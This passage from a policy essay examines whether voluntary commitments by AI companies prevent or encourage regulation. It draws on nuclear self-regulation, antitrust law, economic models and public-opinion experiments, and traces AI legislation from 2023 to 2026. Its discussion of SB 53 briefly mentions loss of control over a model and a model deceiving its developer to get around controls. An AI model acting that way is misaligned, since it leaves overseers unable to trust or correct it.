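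Members might have differed from non-members in ways that made them harder to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to allow for this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at an individual plant. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent between 1988 and 2001, compared with similar plants outside the programme. The size of this estimate depends on whether the factors they chose were suitable, but neither study found the improvement that the programme had promised.

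Self-regulation turned out better in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO's teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. INPO does not publish the grades but shows them to the chief executives as a group, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also takes account of INPO's assessments.

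INPO's advice carries much more weight because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, as Rees shows with the case of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior managers were at fault, and the top executives soon left.

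INPO's members also had less to gain by skimping on safety. Most sold electricity in territories where they had no competitors, and state regulators usually let them recover reasonable costs from customers. In the table above, this is like reducing the reward for going fast from 4 to below 3. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and the White House Accord gives them no regulator or insurer to fear. They do share the nuclear industry's other incentive, which is that one company's accident can hurt them all. OpenAI's breaches in 2026 led to demands for limits on every frontier developer.

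### Antitrust law

INPO's members could share safety knowledge without agreeing to produce less electricity. AI developers that agreed to slow training or delay new models would be limiting what they offer customers. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, without considering the reasons for them. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that breaks the law risks criminal prosecution, and people it has harmed can sue for three times their losses.

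A safety motive may not save such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a professional rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

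Any company may pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and companies may generally publish their safety methods or ask Congress for a law that binds them all. They take on legal risk when they make their pauses depend on one another. According to Siddiqui, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he might seek a coordinated voluntary pause with rival developers. A court could treat an agreement to pause together as evidence of unlawful collusion.

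Antitrust law therefore obstructs the mutual promise that would move both developers in the table from 2 to 3. It also makes enforcing that promise risky. In Han and colleagues' model, developers can punish a partner that cheats. But if several AI companies jointly refused to sell computing power to a rival that had broken their agreement, or to share research with it, a court might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott.

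The government can remove much of this antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement, although private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. Federal officials used this provision in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the act could cover a slowdown, since its purpose is to secure production for national defence.

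## Whether voluntary action weakens the demand for regulation

Even promises that companies keep can leave the public less safe, if they persuade voters and officials to give up on a stricter law that would otherwise have passed. Companies in several industries seem to have made voluntary changes to head off such laws. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford University, gives the example of JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaping devices that restricted shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to teenagers. He thinks the company wanted to avoid a ban on all flavours or on all shop sales. He suggests a similar motive for the "circuit breakers" that a US financial industry body introduced to stop high-frequency trading from crashing the stock market, since the government might otherwise have taxed or banned such trading.

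The effect of a company's voluntary promise on demand for regulation depends on how voters, campaigners and officials respond. The company's motives are hard to prove and do not determine that effect. A sincere promise may still weaken support for a law, and a cynical one may draw attention to a problem that legislators had ignored.

### Offering just enough

Citizens who want a law have to learn about the problem, organise, raise money and lobby legislators. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies volunteer enough protection to make such a campaign not worth the time and money.

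Suppose, for example, that each unit of protection is worth 10 to the public, that a law would deliver 8 units, and that organising to win the law would cost 30. The law would leave the public with a net benefit of 80 − 30 = 50. If companies volunteer 5 units, the public gets the same benefit without a campaign. A law would then add only 3 units, worth 30, which equals the cost of the campaign, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning and the companies can stop at 5.

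In general, the number of units they must volunteer is

v = L − C/b,

where L is the number of units the law would deliver, C is the cost of organising and b is the value of each unit to the public. The answer changes a good deal with the circumstances:

| | Value of each unit | Cost of organising | Units companies must volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Organising is harder | 10 | 60 | 2 |
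| Organising is easier | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| The public is more worried | 20 | 30 | 6.5 |

If organising costs 80 or more, the companies need not volunteer anything. Promises made under a weak threat of regulation are therefore likely to be weak. The AI incidents of summer 2026 probably made the public more worried and campaigns easier to organise, so companies would have to offer more than in 2023 to prevent a law.

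Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett compare citizens entering politics to a rival entering a market. In the usual economic models, an established company keeps a rival out by making entry less profitable. In their model, companies keep citizens out of politics by treating them better. Under certain conditions, voluntary action is therefore a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses, once the costs of influencing policy are included. In the starting case, the public has 50 either way, while the companies provide 5 units instead of 8 and also save whatever they would have spent on fighting the bill.

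Forestalling a law can therefore be harmless, but only if the public knows what it is getting and the companies deliver it. If citizens believe they are getting 5 units and receive only 2, they end up with 20 instead of 50. Such a shortfall can last for years, as it did under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Wang and colleagues found that outsiders could not check much of what AI companies had promised the White House. Companies may also deliver the 5 units at first and withdraw them later, as Anthropic did with its general commitment to pause. Citizens could then start a new campaign, but their allies may have moved on, so organising might be harder the second time.

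The arithmetic also depends on each unit being worth the same. In AI safety the last few steps may matter most, because a test does little good if nothing happens when a model fails it. Suppose the first five units are worth 4 each and the last three are worth 20 each. The law is still worth 80 before the cost of the campaign, but the five voluntary units are worth only 20. A well-informed public would organise, since the law would add 60 at a cost of 30, and companies would have to provide 6.5 units to prevent the campaign. A public that counted the safeguards without knowing which ones mattered would accept five and end up 30 worse off than if it had organised.

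People who take no part in the campaign can lose too. An American AI law could protect someone in Kenya who contributes nothing to the campaign for it. In the starting case, this person would receive 80 from the law and 50 from the voluntary measures, so the companies' offer leaves them 30 worse off even if Americans are no worse off. Many of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe are in this position.

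Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases when membership rose. This supports the claim that the threat of a law makes companies act, but it is not direct evidence that the cuts prevented any law.

### How long governments wait

In the first model, the public gets weaker protection than a law would have provided. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) shows that the public can be worse off even if the voluntary rules are as good as the law, because the government may wait too long for companies to adopt them.

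In one model, a company can adopt rules for itself or the government can impose them by law at any time. The public is equally well protected either way, but a law costs more because officials have to monitor the company and the company has to do paperwork. The government and the company would therefore both prefer voluntary rules to a law, though the company would most like to have no rules at all. If the government expected the company to act soon, it would wait. But if the company knew that the government would wait, it would do nothing. The only stable outcome is that neither can predict when the other will act, and each has some chance of acting in any given year.

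The rates at which they act are

company: r × (s − q)/q

government: r × c/k.

The government gains s a year from having rules, but pays q a year to administer them if it imposes them by law. The company pays c a year to follow the rules, plus k if they are imposed by law. Both discount the future at rate r.

Suppose r is 5 percent, s is 10, q is 2, c is 4 and k is 2. The company then acts at a rate of 0.2 a year and the government at 0.1, so the first rules arrive after 1/0.3, or about 3.3, years on average. There is a one in three chance that they come from the government. The government gains nothing overall by waiting. Regulating at once would have given it a benefit of 8 a year, and the loss from delay exactly cancels the gain it can expect from cheaper voluntary rules. The people the rules protect lose about a seventh of what immediate regulation would have been worth to them, while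 the company benefits from the years without rules.

If the government's administrative cost doubles to 4, the average wait rises to 5.7 years. The chance that the government eventually has to regulate rises from 33 to 57 percent, because the company knows officials are reluctant and is less likely to act first. Dean Ball doubted that an American legislature would pay for a good AI regulator. If he is right, companies have less reason to hurry with their own rules. A wait of several years could also be too long for AI, since some forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues expect automated AI research as early as 2028.

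The result is different if no government is ready to act. Voluntary rules are then the only ones the public can get, and campaigners have to press for them through boycotts. The possibility of self-regulation helps those who want protection and hurts the company, which would otherwise face no demands. This supports part of Karnofsky's argument, that company standards are useful when there is too little political support for a strict law. But it also supports his critics, because the same standards can cause harmful delay when a government would have acted. In the published version, Egorov and Harstad (2017) write that their predictions fit the pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe.

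Pressure on a company can also make a law more likely. In 1995 Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage platform at sea. A boycott cut sales at Shell's German petrol stations by as much as 40 percent, and after two months the company dropped the plan. Years of boycotts against Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula brought no credible voluntary change, but governments intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned the company's promotions. In Egorov and Harstad's model, when a government is able to act, it is more likely to step in during a boycott than at other times, but the company is no more likely to regulate itself. Campaigners who fail to persuade an AI company might therefore still help to bring about a law.

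The model assumes that a company cannot reverse its decision to regulate itself, which fits AI badly. If companies can withdraw their rules, officials have less reason to wait for them. The damage from a withdrawal depends on whether the government can still act. A government with a bill ready and the votes to pass it can respond to a broken promise within months, but one that has dropped the subject may have to start again.

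### Six environmental laws

Both models assume that people respond sensibly to what companies do. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how people actually respond. The experiments covered six environmental issues and included environmental activists, members of the public and government officials. Participants rated their support for a strict law, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about a voluntary programme and rated the law again.

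Some programmes were deep, requiring a substantial change such as making plastic containers with 70 percent recycled material, while shallow ones required only 30 percent. In some versions every company in the industry joined, and in others only half did.

Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek the strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An earlier version, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined.

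The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra describes simulations in which the side favouring regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent with a broad but shallow programme, and 4 percent with a broad and deep one. The shallow programme therefore had about four-fifths of the deep one's effect. A moderate change in opinion can have such a large effect if many people are close to undecided. For example, if 60 of 100 voters rate a law at 55 out of 100, the other 40 rate it at 20, and people vote for anything they rate above 50, the law has a majority. If every rating then falls by 10 points, the law gets no votes. If the 60 supporters had started at 80, they would all still vote for it.

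The simulated figures also show why a programme's depth matters even though people mostly respond to its breadth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law alone would prevent 50 units of harm. A shallow programme prevents 10 alone and 55 together with the law, while a deep one prevents 40 alone and 60 with the law. Treating the share of cases in which the side favouring regulation prevails as the chance of a law, the average harm prevented is:

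- with no programme, 0.68 × 50 = 34;
- with a broad, shallow programme, 0.16 × 55 + 0.84 × 10 = 17.2;
- with a broad, deep programme, 0.04 × 60 + 0.96 × 40 = 40.8.

The deep programme is worth having even though it almost eliminates the chance of a law. The shallow programme reduces that chance less, but it leaves the public much worse off because it does so little when no law follows.

The effect might fade with time, since people gave their second rating shortly after reading about the programme. In real politics, opponents would also be telling them that the programme was inadequate. Participants who answer the same question twice may also feel expected to change their answer. But that cannot explain the whole effect, because people who read that half the industry had joined were also asked twice, and the effect was weaker among them.

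### Promises by nearly all leading AI companies

Several important AI promises have had broad participation. Seven leading companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Sixteen signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, and later signatories brought the total to twenty. Six signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The Accord is shallower than many company frameworks because it sets no level of danger at which work must stop. It resembles the programmes that, in Malhotra's simulations, achieved most of the effect on demand for regulation with a fraction of the effort, although Microsoft's absence might weaken that effect.

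Anthropic's original RSP was demanding, but at first no other company had anything like it. If people judge AI companies as they judge packaging companies, a strict policy at a single developer should do little to weaken support for a law, despite the worries of Leahy, Alfour and Campos. The risk grows when the rest of the industry adopts looser versions, because more companies are then making promises that require less of them. If other companies copied Anthropic's weaker commitments, as GovAI feared, that could weaken support for regulation as well as make AI less safe.

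AI differs from packaging in ways that could change people's reactions. The packaging problem shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of companies that use less plastic, but even if half of all frontier developers are careful, one of the others may still cause a catastrophe. People therefore have even more reason to care how many developers take part. But a voter might think the Accord is complete because its six signatories include the best-known American developers, and not notice that no Chinese company had signed or that a new developer could ignore the pledge.

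Participants in the experiments also knew how much recycled material each programme required. AI pledges rarely give such figures. Some people may distrust a vague promise, while others may imagine that it requires more than it does. Malhotra suggests that independent bodies should monitor what companies do and tell the public. Such reports would help meet the forestalling model's condition that citizens know what they are getting. They would also make it harder for an industry to gain from a promise that requires little.

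### When a company's example helps the law

Voluntary action can also increase support for legislation. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of how people react when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or selling cage-free eggs. Their two competing hypotheses were that people would think the companies were already dealing with the problem, so no law was needed, and that people would realise there was a problem and want the government to act. They found that announced changes can increase support for a law, but that the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements to inform the public.

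Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone adopt the practice the companies had chosen, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programmes. Their apparently conflicting findings can both be true if voluntary action makes people more willing to require what companies already do and less willing to require more than that. The breadth of the programmes may also help explain the difference, since a change by one well-known company obviously leaves other companies for the law to cover.

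If AI works the same way, safety frameworks published by companies should help pass a bill that requires every developer to publish one. They might make it harder to pass a bill that requires a licence for each new model, and harder still to pass a ban on superintelligence. Christiano and MIRI could then both be right about how company policies affect the laws they have in mind. Whether the effect is good would depend on whether a mild law is a step towards a strict one or reduces the pressure for it.

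Political orientation also complicates any prediction. An increase in average support could come from people who already wanted a law, and so change few votes. A smaller increase among the undecided could be enough for a majority.

A company's announcement can change what people believe about a danger as well as what they want done about it. *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, an American Bar Foundation research project, set out in part to explore whether a large energy company's public recognition of climate change makes its customers and shareholders more likely to accept that the problem is real. When an AI company publishes a framework promising safeguards against biological weapons, it also signals that it thinks its product might help someone make one. The promise may reassure people while the warning alarms them, so the net effect could be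 to increase or reduce support for a law.

Regulators can also learn from voluntary action, especially about costs. Suppose a safeguard would prevent harm worth 8, and officials think it equally likely to cost 4 or 20. The average cost is 12, so they do not require it. If a company then adopts the safeguard and remains profitable, officials may conclude that it costs only 4 and make it compulsory.

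Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, call self-regulation a "double-edged sword" for companies because it may prevent legislation, but if legislation passes anyway, regulators may demand more from the companies that have shown they can do more. A company that foresees this has a reason to hold back, or to keep quiet about how little a safeguard cost. Its promises would then be weaker, even though each promise helps the case for a law. Regulators could avoid this problem by applying the same standard to every developer.

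A voluntary measure shows only that the companies that adopted it can operate under it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period may persuade legislators that developers can operate under a 14-day wait, but not under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. Legislators might conclude from Anthropic's withdrawal of its general pause that a pause is too burdensome to require, or that a company can pause only if the law makes its competitors pause as well.

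Under the second reading, careful companies would have an interest in regulation. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists force one company to cut its emissions. That company then wants its rivals to face the same cost, so it supports a law it would previously have opposed. Dana and Nadler mention the less flattering possibility that a company may volunteer costly measures to bring about tougher rules that hurt its rivals. The two explanations are hard to separate in Amodei's case, because a company would lobby for compulsory rules whether it sincerely wanted every developer to be careful or wanted an advantage over its competitors. In either case, its voluntary measures would make a law more likely if legislators took its advice.

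A divided legislature also limits what even helpful examples can achieve. In a model by David Baron, as Egorov and Harstad summarise it, a company satisfies the government's demands up to the point where any attempt at further regulation would end in gridlock. The company does not have to convince the average citizen or legislator. In the United States, a bill normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, so satisfying one of the three may be enough to block it. A pledge could therefore prevent an AI law from passing even if public support for the law barely changed.

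### What people in seven countries want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and found that people in all seven countries strongly agreed that AI requires regulation. Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a greater risk and among those who knew more about AI, but it did not vary significantly with political ideology or trust in technology companies.

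The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology companies would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

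The aim mattered most. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large, or roughly 3 points each. Preferences on these two questions differed between countries:

| | Who should develop the rules? | At what level? |
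|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Companies, by a slight margin | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

The two countries whose agreement matters most for a treaty are thus the two where people do not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg think this may reflect their position as the leading AI powers. This does not necessarily mean that Americans would oppose a treaty, since people across the seven countries rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale on average. People also favoured international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace, where they had no clear preference between governments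 and companies.

The survey found that people preferred government rules, but it did not test whether company promises weaken that preference, because it never told people that companies had promised anything. Hearing that every leading developer has agreed to outside audits might make some people care less about getting government rules and make others want the audits made compulsory. Researchers would have to compare people who had heard about the promises with people who had not. The proposals also concerned work, policing and war, not catastrophic accidents at frontier developers.

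People cared about four times as much about whether a rule aimed at safety as about who wrote it. If the two effects add up, the average respondent would be more likely to choose a safety rule written by companies than an innovation rule written by governments. Companies that convinced the public they were putting safety first might therefore satisfy much of the demand for regulation. But support for regulating AI was already strong, and a moderate fall would not turn a firm supporter into an opponent. Voluntary action is more likely to weaken support for specific strict laws, because their supporters may be less sure of them than of regulation in general.

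A direct test could follow the design of the packaging experiments. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about a strict policy at one developer, a strict policy at every leading developer, a vague pledge signed by all of them, or nothing about company promises. Everyone would then rate two bills, one that made the companies' existing practices compulsory and another that let a regulator stop the training of a dangerous model. If the promises raised support for the first bill and lowered it for the second, the results of Dana and Nadler and of Malhotra and colleagues would both apply to AI. Ideally, the study would include legislative staff as well as voters, and would survey the same people again some months later, after an incident or a broken promise.

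## What happened to AI law after companies made commitments

Legislators have been responding to AI companies' commitments since 2023, and their responses provide some evidence of how commitments affect law, even without an experiment. If commitments are a step towards law, later statutes should borrow from them and go further. If commitments crowd out law, officials should cite them as a reason to wait, and strict bills should fail or be weakened. Both patterns appeared between July 2023 and December 2026, and one bill showed both.

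### Promises meant to last until regulation

The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in 2023 said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The wording leaves unclear how much a law must cover before the commitments lapse, and whether a state law counts. A company might treat a statute on catastrophic risk as a reason to drop all the commitments, including those on labelling AI-made images and studying bias, which the statute would not cover.

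One promise became a legal duty almost at once. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled this one less than 15 months later, on the day he took office in January 2025.

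The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific about what companies had to produce. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Since the signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, legislators in many places could read the same kind of document.

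The weaknesses of the promises also gave people a reason to call for legislation. Biden administration officials were pleased with the companies' progress, according to *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024). But that autumn, former staff and a former OpenAI board member warned a Senate committee that the promises would not withstand the pressure to make money. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the senators that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". Harris, who had also helped draft bills in California, said the industry worked behind the scenes to weaken or kill the ones it disliked.

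### How company frameworks became legal duties

The European Union decided to regulate AI before companies made any of these commitments. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Company frameworks did, however, influence how developers comply with it. The Act requires developers of the most capable models, in general terms, to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how to do this, and it closely resembles a company framework.

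Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer that follows the Code must write a safety framework before putting a model on the market. The framework divides risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has. The developer must also estimate when its models might exceed the highest tier, so that the authorities have time to prepare. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

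Legislators in two US states referred directly to the companies' practice. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI law, the California legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". It also found that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's legislators put almost the same sentence into the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. These findings are the best direct evidence for the stepping-stone view, because legislators presented the voluntary practice as a foundation for the law and its gaps as the reason for passing one. But drafters write findings to justify a bill, and members may have voted for it for other reasons.

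| | Company practice | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Each company decides whether to publish one | Signatories write one before a model goes on the market | Large developers must publish one and follow it | As in California, but described "in detail" |
| Report on a new model | Promised in 2023 for significant public releases | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Public, with summaries of the risk assessments | As in California |
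| Serious incidents | Companies promised to share information, with no deadline | Two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Maximum fine | None | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

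SB 53 also fills some gaps in the 2023 White House commitments. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that year that the commitments did not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company reviews those results before release. The commitment to test models covered major public releases, whereas SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A model can do damage even before release, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

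The statute makes it illegal for a large developer to make a misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger. A company can promise such protection in a voluntary framework, but employees would have to trust it to keep that promise.

SB 53 still leaves the most important decisions to the company. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and can loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have withdrawn its general commitment to pause even if it had been in the framework SB 53 requires, though the law would have required the company to keep the commitment until then.

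The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported casualties, would probably qualify only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

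The fines are small too. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine in Europe is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 percent of turnover. A developer that expected to gain more than the fine by breaking the law would still have a financial reason to do so, although it might fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

### States learn from one another

California's law soon became a model for others. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said her state's RAISE Act built on California's law while the federal government lagged behind, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

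New York also made some parts stricter, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement about its ownership and contacts, and it must help pay for a new office that administers the law. Illinois' SB 315 goes further than either state's law by requiring outside audits. Two California bills addressed who should do such checking, SB 813 through private regulators like those Ball proposed and AB 1405 through a state register of AI auditors.

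The law may have influenced what companies promised on audits. None of the updates that companies gave Miller in 2024 about their White House commitments contained the word "audit". By the time six companies accepted an external auditor or evaluator in the Accord of September 2026, Illinois had its law, and a draft bill in Congress would also have required audits twice a year. The companies may have been trying to satisfy legislators before a federal rule arrived, as the forestalling model predicts.

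That model also predicts that campaigners will stop if companies offer enough. But in California, three advocacy groups pursued SB 53 even though the main developers had already published frameworks. The California Legislature named the groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of the bill.

### Two stricter laws that were nearly in force

A year before SB 53, California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut their models down completely. If a first violation caused harm, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for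 training. For a newly trained model, that maximum would have been at least $10 million, since the bill applied only to those that cost more than $100 million to train.

SB 1047 overlapped with the pledge companies had made in Seoul three months earlier not to release models whose risks exceeded thresholds the companies had set themselves. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed that pledge, and all three opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened enforcement, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

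Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them, so his stated objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53's much lighter burden on companies probably mattered too.

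Opposition from companies may have helped to defeat SB 1047, but that does not mean their promises did. The legislature passed the bill after the Seoul summit, so the promises had not convinced a majority that a law was unnecessary. The record shows that a company can publicly promise something while opposing a law that would require it.

New York's case is closer to crowding out. The version of the RAISE Act that both chambers passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December after negotiating an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also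 cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that much of the new wording came from California. California had built on what companies already did, so a text based on company practice replaced a stricter one that had passed both chambers. If Hochul would otherwise have signed the stricter version, California's example made New York's law weaker, but if she would have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the example gave New York a law it would not otherwise have had.

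### Voluntary action offered in place of law

In the month of the Seoul summit, a British minister said that voluntary agreements were working and that it was too early to legislate. This is consistent with the idea that promises crowd out law. The government also benefited from the voluntary arrangement. Miller reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were letting the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. A law would have given the institute a right to that access, but it needed that right less while companies were cooperating.

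The UK Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. Companies' voluntary cooperation may have made it easier to delay. Ministers also wanted to attract investment in AI and stay close to the United States, so they might have waited anyway.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument, proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules. The European Parliament resisted, and the compromise reached in December kept binding duties for those models.

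OpenAI proposed this exchange more explicitly in a March 2025 submission to the White House. Under a voluntary partnership, developers would share what they had learned with the federal government and get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 includes only a small part of this idea. It lets a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's, but only if the state finds the federal rules at least as strict.

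These proposals show that at least one leading developer hoped voluntary action would replace some binding rules, but not that legislators agreed. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Federal preemption

The president then entered the dispute with an executive order in December 2025 that sought to discourage state AI laws, partly by threatening to withhold federal money. In March 2026 the White House renewed its call for federal preemption, saying that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) describes a bill by six Democratic senators to stop the order from taking effect. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state laws of this kind generally takes an act of Congress, so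 an executive order has limited force by itself.

Preemption could strengthen regulation nationwide if a strict federal law overrode milder state ones. Some of the proposals before Congress in 2026 combined new federal duties with limits on the states, so their overall effect depends on the terms. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required published frameworks, incident reports and audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day, the same amount as California's maximum for a single violation. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

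In July, lawmakers moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require independent verification organisations to review developers, and that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). None of the three state laws appears to give an official that power. Whether a safety advocate would give up the state laws in exchange for it might reasonably depend on how likely the secretary was to use it.

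The federal government was pursuing voluntary measures at the same time. A June executive order asked developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House was negotiating voluntary standards with developers while members of both chambers introduced bills for testing and emergency shutdown. The voluntary programme had evidently not persuaded those members to hold off on legislation.

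On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, 18 months after it had proposed a voluntary partnership. A developer can want such rules because they bind its competitors or because one federal law would be easier to follow than several state ones. A company that mainly wants to restrain competitors can accept a federal minimum that states may exceed, while one that mainly wants uniform rules needs Congress to override stricter state laws.

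### The bill blocked on the day of the Accord

On 29 September, while technology executives were at the White House for the meeting that produced the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident imminently threatened national security. The bill would have replaced the voluntary review under the June order with a compulsory one.

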